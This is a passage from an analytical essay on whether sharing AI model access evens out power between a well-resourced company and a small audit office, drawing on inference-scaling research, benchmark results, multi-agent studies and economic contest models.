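In the earlier example, tasks that needed 100 times as many tokens cut the number of copies each side could run to a hundredth. Ord bases his analysis on the same arithmetic in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, published in February 2025 and revised that October. Developers had long improved their models mainly by scaling up *pre-training*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Ord asks what would change if this scaling slowed and improvements came instead from using more compute each time someone uses the model.

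If a new model needs 100 times the inference to reach a given level of performance, its developer can use it for only 1% as many tasks as a model that reached that level through pre-training. Alternatively, the developer could run the same number of copies 100 times more slowly. AI systems might then lose their current speed advantage over people. The first systems to match human workers could also cost more than those workers, in which case developers couldn't immediately use them to earn profits to spend on more chips. Ord sees an advantage in this, since governments and safety researchers could study the systems before the systems transformed society.

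This weakens one fear behind the objection, because the company gets 60,000 copies instead of the 6 million it might have had. But the audit office's position relative to the company is unchanged at best.

Ord also notes that someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training but still has to pay to run the model, so the theft saves little when running costs dominate. The same reasoning applies to open-weight models, which become less useful to their users and less worrying as a source of dangerous capabilities. It also applies to a model-access mandate, since the recipients get a model that someone else paid to train but still have to pay to run it. As inference grows, training becomes a smaller part of the total cost of using the model, and it matters more who has the chips.

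A formula in the appendix of the October version shows when running costs dominate. Leaving out the later stages of training, Ord approximates the compute used over a model's lifetime as

*C* ≈ *n* × *D* + *d* × *n* × *I*

where *n* is the number of weights, *D* the number of tokens in the training data, *d* the number of questions that people ask the model and *I* the number of tokens per answer. The first term is training and the second is use. For a model of about GPT-4's level Ord takes *D* as 10 trillion and *I* as 1,000, so use overtakes training after 10 billion questions. If each answer took 100,000 tokens, use would overtake training after 100 million.

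The same formula explains an exception that Ord added in October to his discussion of stolen weights. When *d* is very small, even enormous answers add little to the total. Some misusers need only a few excellent answers, for example on how to obtain a chemical or biological weapon. More inference helps them because it can bring models that would otherwise be too weak up to the level they need. At the illustrative 1,000 tokens per second per chip, someone with 16 chips could answer 100 questions in about a week, using 100 million tokens on each. Limited compute is therefore much better protection against people who need a lot of AI work than against people who need a little. Legitimate users with a few hard questions also benefit. The audit office, for example, can use all its chips to settle one difficult point of law.

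The October version is more cautious overall. In February Ord wrote that inference scaling would reduce the value of securing weights, but in October he wrote that it would "somewhat" reduce it. He also acknowledges that the gains from extra inference often stop after a few orders of magnitude. The next section presents measurements of this limit.

Some laws identify dangerous models by the compute used to train them. Ord suggested in February that a tenfold increase in inference is worth about a fivefold increase in pre-training. By that estimate, a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations, below the European Union's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>, could perform like one trained with nearly 10<sup>27</sup> if its user ran 10,000 times as much inference. Developers can also spread inference over many sites more easily than training. Chips would then matter more for power, but governments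 would find it harder to track who was using them, and Ord expects export controls and the monitoring of data centers to become less effective.

All of this assumes that the extra inference is used to answer people's requests. Developers can also use it during training. They can let a model reason at length, train a new model to give equally good answers without the long reasoning, and repeat the process with the new model. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, did something similar with AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. The final program reached a rating of 5,185, far above any human player, with the search it normally used to choose moves. Without search it still reached 3,055, the level of a professional. Ord wrote in October 2025 that no laboratory had yet been seen to succeed with this method on language models.

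If it did work, the developer would do the long reasoning once, and each copy would then need little compute to run. The weights would regain their value, and a mandate that covered the newest model would give the gains to everyone who received it. But Ord warns that a developer could greatly improve its models this way without anyone outside the company knowing, and the audit office can't demand access to a model if it doesn't know the model exists.

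## What more inference compute adds to the same model

Premise 5, that the remaining inequality defeats the purpose of the mandate, is weaker the sooner the gains from extra inference level off.

A buyer with 100 times more inference compute can use it in four ways. The model can work longer on one task or attempt the same task many times from scratch. Several copies can divide a task and work as a team, or they can take on more separate tasks. The *returns to inference compute*, meaning how much results improve as the buyer spends more on the same model, differ greatly between these uses.

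### Working longer on one task

In September 2024, OpenAI reported that o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, became more accurate in competition mathematics as it used more compute for reasoning. Extra tokens let a model plan, check its steps and drop an approach that fails. An agent can also run programs and use the results. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the gains depend on the task and on how the system checks its work.

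In March 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which described tests it had run with the security company Irregular. AISI gave models up to 50 million tokens per attempt on a set of private hacking tasks, far more than such tests usually allow. Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. If a doubling added four points (an invented figure), 100 times the tokens would add about 27. For about 8% of the tasks, models succeeded only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the larger budgets than older ones did.

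AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses such gains as a time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, since the longest task in the suite takes a person 12 hours. No model finished The Last Ones, an AISI simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with a limit below 30 million tokens.

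Results vary much more outside cybersecurity. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on five benchmarks with larger budgets than evaluators normally use. It also compared using a fixed number of tokens in one long run with splitting them across ten short runs. The table gives averages across the models. In the last two columns, a set of runs counts as successful if any of its answers is right.

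| Benchmark | Token budget raised from usual to tested | Gain in points | One long run | Ten short runs, same total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
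| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

On HealthBench, the score hardly changed when the inference budget grew more than 600-fold. The two software benchmarks are weaker evidence of saturation than they seem, because their budgets less than doubled, and a score that grows logarithmically with the budget would rise little over that range. The FrontierMath figures come from only twelve problems.

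One reason for the flat curves is that the models began repeating themselves before they used all their tokens. McFadyen and colleagues stopped a run when a second model judged at least three answers in a row to be equivalent. On FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, at least 92% of the unsuccessful runs without feedback ended this way. A higher token limit would not have helped those runs, because they ended before reaching the existing one.

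Irregular measures *cost per success*, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high at small budgets because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again as more tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. Past the lowest point, a buyer does better to stop the run and start again.

### Repeated attempts and the need for a checker

A fresh attempt may avoid the mistake that ruined the last one. Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability *p*, regardless of how the other attempts went. All *k* attempts then fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

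1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

| Chance per attempt (*p*) | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 0.00001 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When *p* is 0.3, ten attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success, so further attempts can add less than three percentage points. When *p* is 0.001, 100 attempts will probably all fail, while 10,000 will almost certainly produce a success. Extra compute therefore gives its owner the greatest advantage on tasks that the model nearly always fails on a single attempt.

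The formula also suggests why success across a whole set of tasks can rise with the logarithm of compute. A task usually takes around 1/*p* attempts to solve. If a set has as many tasks with *p* between 1/100 and 1/10 as between 1/1,000 and 1/100, and so on, each tenfold increase in attempts lets the model solve roughly the same number of additional tasks. On a single very hard task, by contrast, doubling the attempts nearly doubles the chance of success, as long as success remains unlikely.

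All of this assumes that attempts are independent. Suppose a model solves one in a thousand tasks on its first attempt. If it has a 0.1% chance on every task, 10,000 attempts at each would solve nearly all of them. If it instead solves one task every time and the other 999 never, the extra attempts would add nothing. The average success rate is the same in both cases, so a buyer can't use it to predict how much repeated attempts would help.

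Someone also has to recognise the successful attempt. Suppose *p* is 0.001 and a checker accepts every right answer but also 1% of wrong ones. A million attempts would produce about 1,000 right answers and 10,000 wrong ones that pass, so an accepted answer would be right only about 9% of the time. Ten million attempts would produce ten times as many of both, so the share would stay at 9%. Without a checker, the buyer can take the most common answer, but this fails if the model gives one wrong answer more often than the right one. If 30% of attempts give the right answer and 40% give the same wrong one, more attempts make the wrong answer more likely to be the most common.

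In the HealthBench row above, ten short runs did far better than one long run, although extra tokens alone added almost nothing, because McFadyen and colleagues counted the best answer in each set, as scored against criteria written by physicians. A patient with ten pieces of advice would not have those scores to help choose the best one. When the researchers counted a run's last answer instead of its best, HealthBench results fell more than those of any other benchmark, because models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A small pilot suggested that having another model choose the answer could recover much of this loss on some benchmarks.

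Many useful tasks, such as making a program faster, have no single right answer, only better and worse ones. If one side makes *n* independent attempts at such a task and the other makes *m* with the same model, each attempt is equally likely to be the best, so the first side has the best one with probability *n*/(*n* + *m*). With 100 times as many attempts it wins 99% of the time, and with the company's 300 to 1 it wins 99.7%. The margin may still be small. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 100 attempts is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 100 times as many is about 3.9 above it.

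*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) compares real agents against this result. Four agent systems, including Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.8, were given up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 open-ended problems in algorithms, machine learning and chip programming. At first, agents usually improved faster by continuing a session than they would have by starting independent attempts, but at the largest budgets the reverse was true for all four. On a puzzle about packing shapes, three sessions that shared 100 million tokens beat both a single long session and ten short ones. Their ratings imply that they would win about 82% of comparisons with the long session and 89% with the short ones.

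Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent commits early to an approach and finds it harder to abandon as the session goes on. In a simple model of this, each session keeps the approach it happened to start with. As sessions grow very long, one with 100 times the tokens of another beats it only half the time, because the choice of approach matters more than anything done afterwards. In one programming contest where agents and people were compared on the same clock, the agents levelled off while the ten best people kept improving for days and overtook them. A buyer who puts a hundredfold increase in tokens into one session may therefore waste most of it, even though spreading the same tokens over several sessions would have helped.

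### A test on unsolved mathematics

Mathematics is nearly ideal for repeated attempts, because a computer can verify a proof written in the programming language Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a set of 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose those he considered most interesting and difficult. A human solution to any of them would have merited a paper in a high-level journal. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, without internet access, and a program designed to resist cheating checks the result.

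In the main run, each of five models had one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, for $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none. Its 68 attempts, at up to $300 each, cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution. Someone with only $300 would have had about a 3% chance of solving a conjecture picked at random.

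In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom meant to limit each attempt to $300 but accidentally gave GPT-6 Astra a larger budget. OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, so they measured its spending at an older model's prices, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that reached the limit actually cost between $545 and $572. In that run, GPT-6 Astra also disproved a 1931 conjecture, the first listed on Bloom's website, at a cost of $405. Adamczewski and Bloom did not count this solution because it cost more than $300, but it raised the total from two to three on less than twice the intended budget.

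Epoch AI then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, many of them with larger budgets. Across all attempts, which cost over $220,000 in total, the model solved five of the 68.

| Conjecture | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| No. 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| No. 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| No. 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| No. 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| No. 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
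| 56 others, taken together | 0 of 172 | none |

So eleven times the spending produced two and a half times as many solutions. That ratio is only a rough guide to returns, because Adamczewski and Bloom varied the budgets and the agent's set-up and did not try every conjecture equally often. The success counts are more informative. The model did not need repeated attempts to solve the first two conjectures in the table. For the last two it solved, a single attempt would probably have failed, but if the true chance of success is one in three per attempt, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 98% of the time.

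The 56 failures are harder to interpret because the model may have had a small chance of solving these conjectures or none at all. If every attempt had a 1% chance of success, all 172 attempts would still fail about 18% of the time. A hundred more attempts at each conjecture would then solve about 35 of the 56, at a cost of about $1.7 million at $300 per attempt. If the chance is zero for all of them, the same spending would solve none. Other models or people might still be able to solve them. By 29 October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, many of them in one OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. Because that count includes work by people and other models, it does not show how many GPT-6 Astra could have solved with more compute.

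Some attempts also arrived at the same ideas. On first inspection, Adamczewski and Bloom thought the six disproofs of No. 74 contained three distinct arguments, and the two disproofs of No. 1 were essentially the same. Rediscovering a proof does no harm when one proof is enough, but extra attempts add fewer new ideas than their number suggests.

### Teams that divide a task

Copies of a model can also share the work on one task. How much time they save depends on how much of the task they can do in parallel. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) adapts a formula that engineers use for parallel computers. If a fraction *F* of the work can go to separate agents, *N* is the number of agents and *E* is the share of their effort that remains after coordination, the team is faster than one agent by a factor of

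1 / ((1 − *F*) + *F*/(*N* × *E*))

The paper's example is a code review in which both *F* and *E* are 0.8. Two agents finish 1.43 times as fast as one, four agents 2.22 times and eight agents 3.08 times. By the same formula, 100 agents are 4.76 times as fast and 10,000 are just under 5 times. A fifth of the work has to happen in sequence, which limits any team to 5 times the speed of one agent, so going from 100 agents to 10,000 adds very little. Coordination may also become harder as a team grows, which would lower *E* and could make a large team slower than a small one.

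Experiments confirm that the type of task matters more than the number of agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations. The best team scored 80.8% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides naturally into parts. On a planning task where each step constrained the next, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by as much as 70%. Using a team also tended to lower performance when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. But the study gave each team the same total compute as the single agent, so it tested whether dividing a fixed amount of compute among several agents improves results. An owner with more compute could give each member of the team as much as the single agent had.

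Running more identical agents may add little, because they tend to reason in similar ways. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) had groups of 2 to 16 agents answer questions by voting or debate. Groups of identical agents improved little beyond about four members. In votes, two agents with different models and instructions scored 67.7%, while sixteen identical agents scored 65.3%. Yang and colleagues also estimated that, on a set of science questions, the answers from a group of identical agents contained only about 1.2 independent lines of reasoning.

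If access to a second developer's model can help more than fourteen extra copies of the first, a model-access mandate that covers several developers may help the audit office more than one that covers only the best model. The company could mix models as well. The study used small models, with 7 to 8 billion weights, and questions that the group had to settle without a checker, so its results may not carry over to strong agents that can test their work.

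In other studies, adding identical agents improved results on some tasks but not all. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), performance rose with the first few agents and then fell, while the number of tokens grew with the square of the team's size. On logic questions, eight copies of Llama 3.1 70B did markedly worse than one. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) reports that four agents working in parallel beat one agent on three of four open-ended tasks. On one of the three, a programming contest problem, they did 21% better, but the second half of their budget improved the result by only 1.2%. The extra agents brought no gain on the fourth task, improving the training of a small language model.

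Larger teams of agents have helped in some searches but not others. *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026) describes groups of communicating agents that searched for structures in two theoretical models of a material. They found better structures than isolated agents with the same instructions and tools. In the first model, the best score rose from 7.06 with 5 agents to 10.56 with 18, but only to 10.76 with 48. In the second, the larger team brought no gain, as 5 agents scored 16.29 and 48 scored 16.05.

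These experiments involve far fewer agents than the millions of copies the company could run, partly because they need so many chips. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) used 40 H200 chips to run a single team of 100 agents that tried to speed up a chip program, and another 100 H100s to time the results, all for 12 hours. The researchers therefore ran single teams of 16 to 100 agents on only four tasks, with at most five runs per size. The audit office could run seven such teams at once on its thousand chips, while a university department with eight chips could not run one.

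### Logarithmic returns and separate tasks

These results can support a strong case against the objection. The company's 300-to-1 advantage in chips amounts to about eight doublings. At the invented rate of four percentage points per doubling, it would raise the chance of success on a single task by 33 points, and by less if the curve levels off or the office is already close to certain success. Better models can reach near-certain success with less compute. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in its cyber suite with only 2.5 million tokens, so more compute could add almost nothing on those tasks.

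Extra compute that only slightly raises average performance across many tasks can still determine whether a particular problem gets solved. An attempt at Erdős's conjecture No. 571 with $617 to spend produced a proof, but it would have failed if it had stopped at $300. If only one side can afford the extra compute, only that side gets the result.

But a threshold separates the office from the company only if it lies between the amounts of compute they have, and the thresholds in published tests are mostly too low for that. AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At the illustrative rate of 1,000 tokens per second per chip, the office's thousand chips produce 86 billion tokens a day, enough for 1,700 runs of 50 million tokens even if every token were output. The office could also handle tasks that take a person a week, which AISI estimates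 need billions of tokens.

The company would have a capability that the office lacks only on much larger tasks. A task that needed 10 trillion tokens would take the company's 300,000 chips less than ten hours and the office nearly four months. It is unknown whether current models could make good use of that many tokens on one task. The largest budget AISI mentions is a billion tokens, which a recent model used to rebuild existing software from scratch.

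Logarithmic returns limit an owner least when it uses extra compute to take on more tasks instead of using more on each. Suppose both sides search programs for security flaws, with one attempt of 50 million tokens per program, and find a flaw in 5% of them (an invented figure). The office can search about 1,700 programs a day and find 86 flaws, while the company can search 518,000 and find 26,000. The company finds 300 times as many flaws with 300 times the compute, because diminishing returns apply to longer attempts and both sides use the same number of tokens per program.

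This proportion holds only while there are more programs worth searching. A sensible owner starts with the most important programs, so later ones may be worth less. If the second program is worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on, the company's 300 times as many searches are worth only about 1.7 times as much as the office's. If all the programs matter equally, the company's searches are worth 300 times as much. Messages to individual voters are closer to the equal case, since each voter has one vote, but a few government decisions matter far more than the rest, so advice to a government is closer to the unequal case.

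## How unequal amounts of AI work become unequal power

If the company can search 300 times as many programs for software flaws as the audit office, it is doing more work. Premise 1 of the objection also links that extra work to power.

Here, *power* means the ability to get one's way against opposition. It differs from capability, which is what an actor can do when nobody resists, and from wealth, which buys what other people are willing to sell. The company has more of both than the audit office. But if a court orders the company to open its records and the police are ready to enforce the order, the office has power over the company in that matter. Unlike capability, power is also relative. If the company and the office both become ten times as good at writing legal briefs, both are more capable, but neither has gained power over the other.

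### Uses of AI that are not contests

*The theory of contests*, a survey of how economists model such struggles, lists the elements of a contest, including the contenders, their efforts beforehand, a prize, and a function that turns those efforts into chances of winning it. Many uses of AI involve no such prize. A clinic that translates leaflets for its patients, like the person claiming a housing benefit, may need only one copy of a model, and the company's six million copies don't leave the clinic worse off.

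The clinic may still have to compete with the company for chip time, and pay more when chips are scarce. Some uses also become competitive when many people adopt them. A better covering letter helps an applicant get a job only if the other applicants' letters don't improve as much. A company that earns billions from translation can also spend the money on lobbying. So the distinction doesn't refute premise 1, but limits it to activities in which an opponent's effort offsets one's own.

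### The contest formula

Suppose one side of a contest puts in effort *x* and the other *y*. In the most common model, the first side wins with probability

*x*<sup>*r*</sup> / (*x*<sup>*r*</sup> + *y*<sup>*r*</sup>)

The economist Gordon Tullock used this formula in 1980 to study rent-seeking, in which interest groups spend money to win favours from a government. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, point to an earlier use in a 1958 model of advertising. The exponent *r* is the contest's *decisiveness*, or how strongly a lead in effort raises the chance of winning. The term comes from Hirshleifer's *The Macrotechnology of Conflict* (2000), which applies this kind of model to war, politics, strikes, lawsuits and crime.

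The table gives the stronger side's chance of winning.

| Lead in effort | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 52.7% | 63.4% | 75% | 90% |
| 30 to 1 | 58.4% | 84.6% | 96.8% | 99.9% |
| 300 to 1 | 63.9% | 94.5% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |

With a 300-to-1 lead, the company almost always wins if *r* is 1. If *r* is 0.5, the office wins about one contest in 18, and if *r* is 0.1, more than one in three. People who agree on every figure about chips can therefore still disagree about whether the gap matters, because they assume different values of *r* or are thinking of different contests.

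The exponent also determines how many chips the office would need to win one contest in four against the company's 300,000. It would need 100,000 if *r* is 1, about 33,000 if *r* is 0.5, and five if *r* is 0.1. Five chips are too few to hold the weights of some large models.

Jia and colleagues set out the assumptions behind the formula. Only the ratio of the efforts matters, so 300,000 chips against 1,000 gives the same odds as 300 against one. Neither side has a built-in advantage. With more than two contenders, the relative chances of any two don't depend on what the others do, though some empirical work suggests this assumption fails in many real contests. One way to derive the formula is to suppose that each side's performance is its effort multiplied by a certain kind of luck. The smaller *r* is, the more luck matters. When *r* is zero, luck alone decides the contest, and as *r* grows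 without limit, the larger effort becomes certain to win.

When one side's effort counts for more than the other's, as it could if that side had a better model, economists multiply its term in the formula by a weight. To cancel a 300-to-1 lead, the office would need 300 times the company's weight if *r* is 1, about 17 times if *r* is 0.5, and 1.8 times if *r* is 0.1. So when *r* is low, a modest lead in model quality can matter as much as an enormous lead in the amount of AI work, and requiring that both sides get the same model may remove the more important of the company's two advantages.

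*Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) questions whether only the ratio of efforts matters. If it did, a side that made no effort would lose everything to an opponent that made any effort at all. An audit office without AI still has inspectors and legal powers, so its effort isn't zero. If AI work were the only effort counted, the formula would mean that an actor with exclusive access to AI always wins, and that access to the model would raise the office's chance of winning from zero to 36% at *r* = 0.1 but only to 0.3% at *r* = 1.

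Hirshleifer's alternative makes the chance of winning depend on the difference between the efforts:

1 / (1 + e<sup>*k*(*y* − *x*)</sup>)

Here *k* has much the same role as *r*. He expects the ratio formula to suit struggles on an open field with full information, and the difference formula to suit struggles where the weaker side has refuges, information is poor or the winner tires. The choice of formula affects what sharing compute would achieve. Suppose the company has 300,000 chips and the office 1,000, and each receives another 100,000. The company's lead shrinks from 300 to 1 to about 4 to 1, and under the ratio formula with *r* = 1 the office's chance rises from 0.3% to 20%. Under the difference formula its chance stays the same, because it is still 299,000 chips behind.

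Under the difference formula, one side may also give up the contest. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The first side spends about 66, and the second does best to spend nothing and accept a 6.7% chance of winning. This result comes from unequal stakes, but unequal costs could have a similar effect. An audit office might drop an investigation if the company has a far larger AI fleet, even though it would have pursued the case if their fleets were of similar size.

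A low *r* protects the office less when it competes with the company many times. At *r* = 0.1, the company wins 64% of single contests, but it would win a majority of 101 independent contests more than 99% of the time. Repetition helps the office if it needs to win only once, for example to get a ruling that stops a project. Over ten contests, its chance of winning at least one is about 99% at *r* = 0.1, but only 3% at *r* = 1. The office could also concentrate its chips. If it put them all into one contest while the company spread its own evenly over 100, the company would have only three times as many chips in that contest, and the office would win it a quarter of the time even at *r* = 1.

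### Decisiveness in different fields

An experimenter could measure *r* for AI work by giving two opponents the same model but different amounts of inference, and recording how often each won. AISI's cyber tests varied the amount of inference, but the models worked on a task rather than against an opponent. Records of real contests are also hard to use because, as Jia and colleagues explain, researchers seldom observe effort directly, and the course of a contest can change how hard the contenders try. Basketball teams with a large lead rest their best players, so in an earlier study Jia left out games in which one team led by 20 points or more after three quarters. Similarly, a company sure of beating the audit office might use few of its chips, and the result would be a poor guide to what its full effort could achieve. For now, any value of *r* for AI rests mostly on reasoning about how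 each kind of contest works.

The case for an *r* near 1 is strongest in research, including military research. Jia and colleagues report a proof that a tournament won by the best of many independent attempts is equivalent to Tullock's contest with *r* = 1, if the value of the prize can vary with the number of attempts. In a race to be first, *r* depends on how much extra effort speeds up discovery. If doubling the number of copies doubles the chance of finding the answer on a given day, *r* is 1. If it raises that chance by 41%, *r* is 0.5, and if it raises it by 7%, *r* is 0.1. Copies that duplicate one another's work or have to wait for one another's results lower *r*.

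Forethought calculates that the biggest AI company could run between a million and 10 billion copies of an AI by 2030, if AI needed as much computation as a human brain to do the same work. Because the copies would work around the clock, they would do the work of 5 million to 50 billion people. The range is wide because estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of 10,000, but most of the range is above the equivalent of about 20 million full-time workers now in research and development worldwide.

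Fighting may be even more decisive. In Lanchester's 1916 equations of combat, the larger force always wins, after adjusting for fighting effectiveness. Hirshleifer treats this as the limit of the contest formula as *r* goes to infinity. He also cites T. N. Dupuy's study of Allied and German forces in the Second World War, in which extra strength generally brought the steepest gains when the two sides were close to equal. A research lead that produced only a somewhat stronger army could therefore decide a war. Seizing a state may take much less force, since Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions.

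**Software flaws.** An attacker and a defender often race to find the same flaws. If each side's chance of finding a flaw first is proportional to its search effort, *r* is 1, and an attacker with 300 times the defender's compute finds 99.7% of the flaws first. A defender gains less from the same lead, because an attacker may need only one flaw. With 300 times the attacker's compute, the defender would still lose the race for at least one of 20 flaws about 6% of the time, and for at least one of 300 flaws about 63% of the time. Even after a defender finds a flaw, every organization that uses the program has to install the patch, and running more copies of a model doesn't make a cautious hospital update its machines sooner. A defender may therefore gain more from starting early than from running more copies.

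**Lawsuits.** Jia and colleagues describe a model of a trial in which the judge starts with a probability that one side is right and updates it using the evidence. The judge multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two sides' evidence, raised to a power that corresponds to *r*. Suppose the judge initially gives the company a 10% chance of being right, and the company produces 300 times as much evidence as the office. The company's chance rises to 97% at *r* = 1, 66% at *r* = 0.5 and 16% at *r* = 0.1. The support for using a power comes from experiments on how people perceive things like brightness and loudness, which is quite different from how judges weigh evidence.

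The judge in this model doesn't know how much effort each side made. A real judge who knew that the company had 300 times as many agents looking for helpful documents could discount what they found. But courts don't decide by lottery. A judge who rules for whichever side is more likely to be right will always rule for the company if it is 66% likely to be right and never if it is 16% likely, so a moderate lead in persuasion can become a certain win.

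A case file also contains a fixed number of documents, so once both sides can read all of them, running more copies of a model will reveal little new. The amount of AI work probably matters a great deal when a side has to review a huge number of records before a deadline, and much less when the dispute is about one point of law.

**Negotiation and markets.** *Agentic Inequality* warns that differences in agents' capabilities could leave the weaker party with a worse deal, citing work by Zhu and colleagues from 2025. This warning is about the quality of agents, which an equal-access mandate would make more equal, and it tells us little about the effect of having more of them. The gain from bargaining is also limited. If a buyer would pay up to $100 and the seller would accept $80, they are bargaining over $20. Hirshleifer notes that the contest formula can describe shares of a prize as well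 as chances of winning it. By that formula, a seller with a 300-to-1 lead would get $98.90 at *r* = 0.5, compared with $90 from an even split. Extra copies may help more before the talks begin, when they can look for better offers elsewhere, but one competent agent can compare a hundred offers for a consumer.

In markets, a firm can use more AI work to become richer without making anyone else poorer. *Agentic Inequality* suggests that large firms could use more agents to automate their operations and innovate faster than small rivals can. But customers would benefit if cheap agents also helped start-ups to compete. Sellers might also gain while their customers lose, without outdoing each other, because pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high without an explicit agreement. A contest is close to an auction when the first to act takes everything, as when traders respond to the same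 news. Even then, the speed of the fastest copy of an AI model matters more than the number of copies.

**Persuasion and lobbying.** In a Forethought footnote on campaigning, deal-making and political strategy, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar write that adding more experts seems to help less in these areas than in technological research. They offer this as an impression, without data. They say it also makes superhuman political AI harder to describe, because they can't simply imagine a huge number of experts working very fast. They still think it plausible that an actor who alone controlled such AI could use it to win landslide elections, but sharing the model would remove that advantage because it depends on exclusive access.

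How much influence extra volume brings depends largely on how the audience treats it. If a ministry counts the responses to a public consultation, a company that submits 300 times as many gets 300 times the weight, and *r* is 1. If officials group together all the responses that make the same argument, extra responses matter only when they make a new one, and *r* is close to zero. Similarly, a voter who reads three political messages a day will mostly read the company's if they are picked at random from all those that arrive, but will hardly notice how many the company has sent if they read only messages from familiar senders.

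Lobbying often ends with no change at all. Jia and colleagues discuss versions of the formula that allow for a draw by adding a constant to the denominator. If this constant, representing the status quo, is 1,000, the company's effort is 300 and the office's is 1, with *r* = 1, the company gets the law it wants 23% of the time and nothing changes 77% of the time. If both sides do ten times as much AI work, the company's chance rises to 75%, although its lead over the office is still 300 to 1. So political inertia that protects a state from today's lobbyists may protect it less as total AI work grows.

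Institutions can partly choose how decisive a contest is. According to Jia and colleagues, an official who wants unequal contenders to put in as much total effort as possible will often do best to give the weaker one extra weight. A court or an election authority could limit pages or airtime for a different purpose, to stop the better-equipped side from winning by submitting or broadcasting more.

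### What AI work needs from elsewhere

All these examples treat AI work as if it were a side's whole effort. In practice, as Jia and colleagues note, effort is usually the product of many inputs. A simple way to allow for this is to write

effort = *A*<sup>*a*</sup> × *O*<sup>1 − *a*</sup>

where *A* is AI work, *O* is everything else and *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much AI work contributes. If both sides have the same *O*, the exponent on their AI work is *a* times *r*. At *r* = 1 and *a* = 0.3, the company's 300-to-1 lead in AI work gives it an 85% chance of winning. At *a* = 0.1, its chance is 64%, the same as in a contest where AI work is everything and *r* is 0.1. A contest can thus be very decisive and still respond only weakly to chips.

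But a company with more chips will often have more of the other inputs too. If it has ten times the office's *O*, its chance at *a* = 0.3 goes back up from 85% to 97%. Other inputs protect the office only where they are spread more equally than chips, or where the office has something the company can't easily get.

One such input is people's time to check the agents' work, which can limit output before computing power does. If every legal filing needs a lawyer's signature and the company has ten times as many lawyers as the office, it can file only ten times as much. The company could hire more lawyers or persuade the court to accept filings that only an AI has checked. *Agentic Inequality* predicts that managing agents will take less technical skill as people become able to assign complex tasks in ordinary language. In a fictional scenario by Forethought, the head of a national AI project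 replaces dozens of human research teams with AI systems that answer only to him. How close reality could come to this depends on how well AI systems can catch one another's mistakes.

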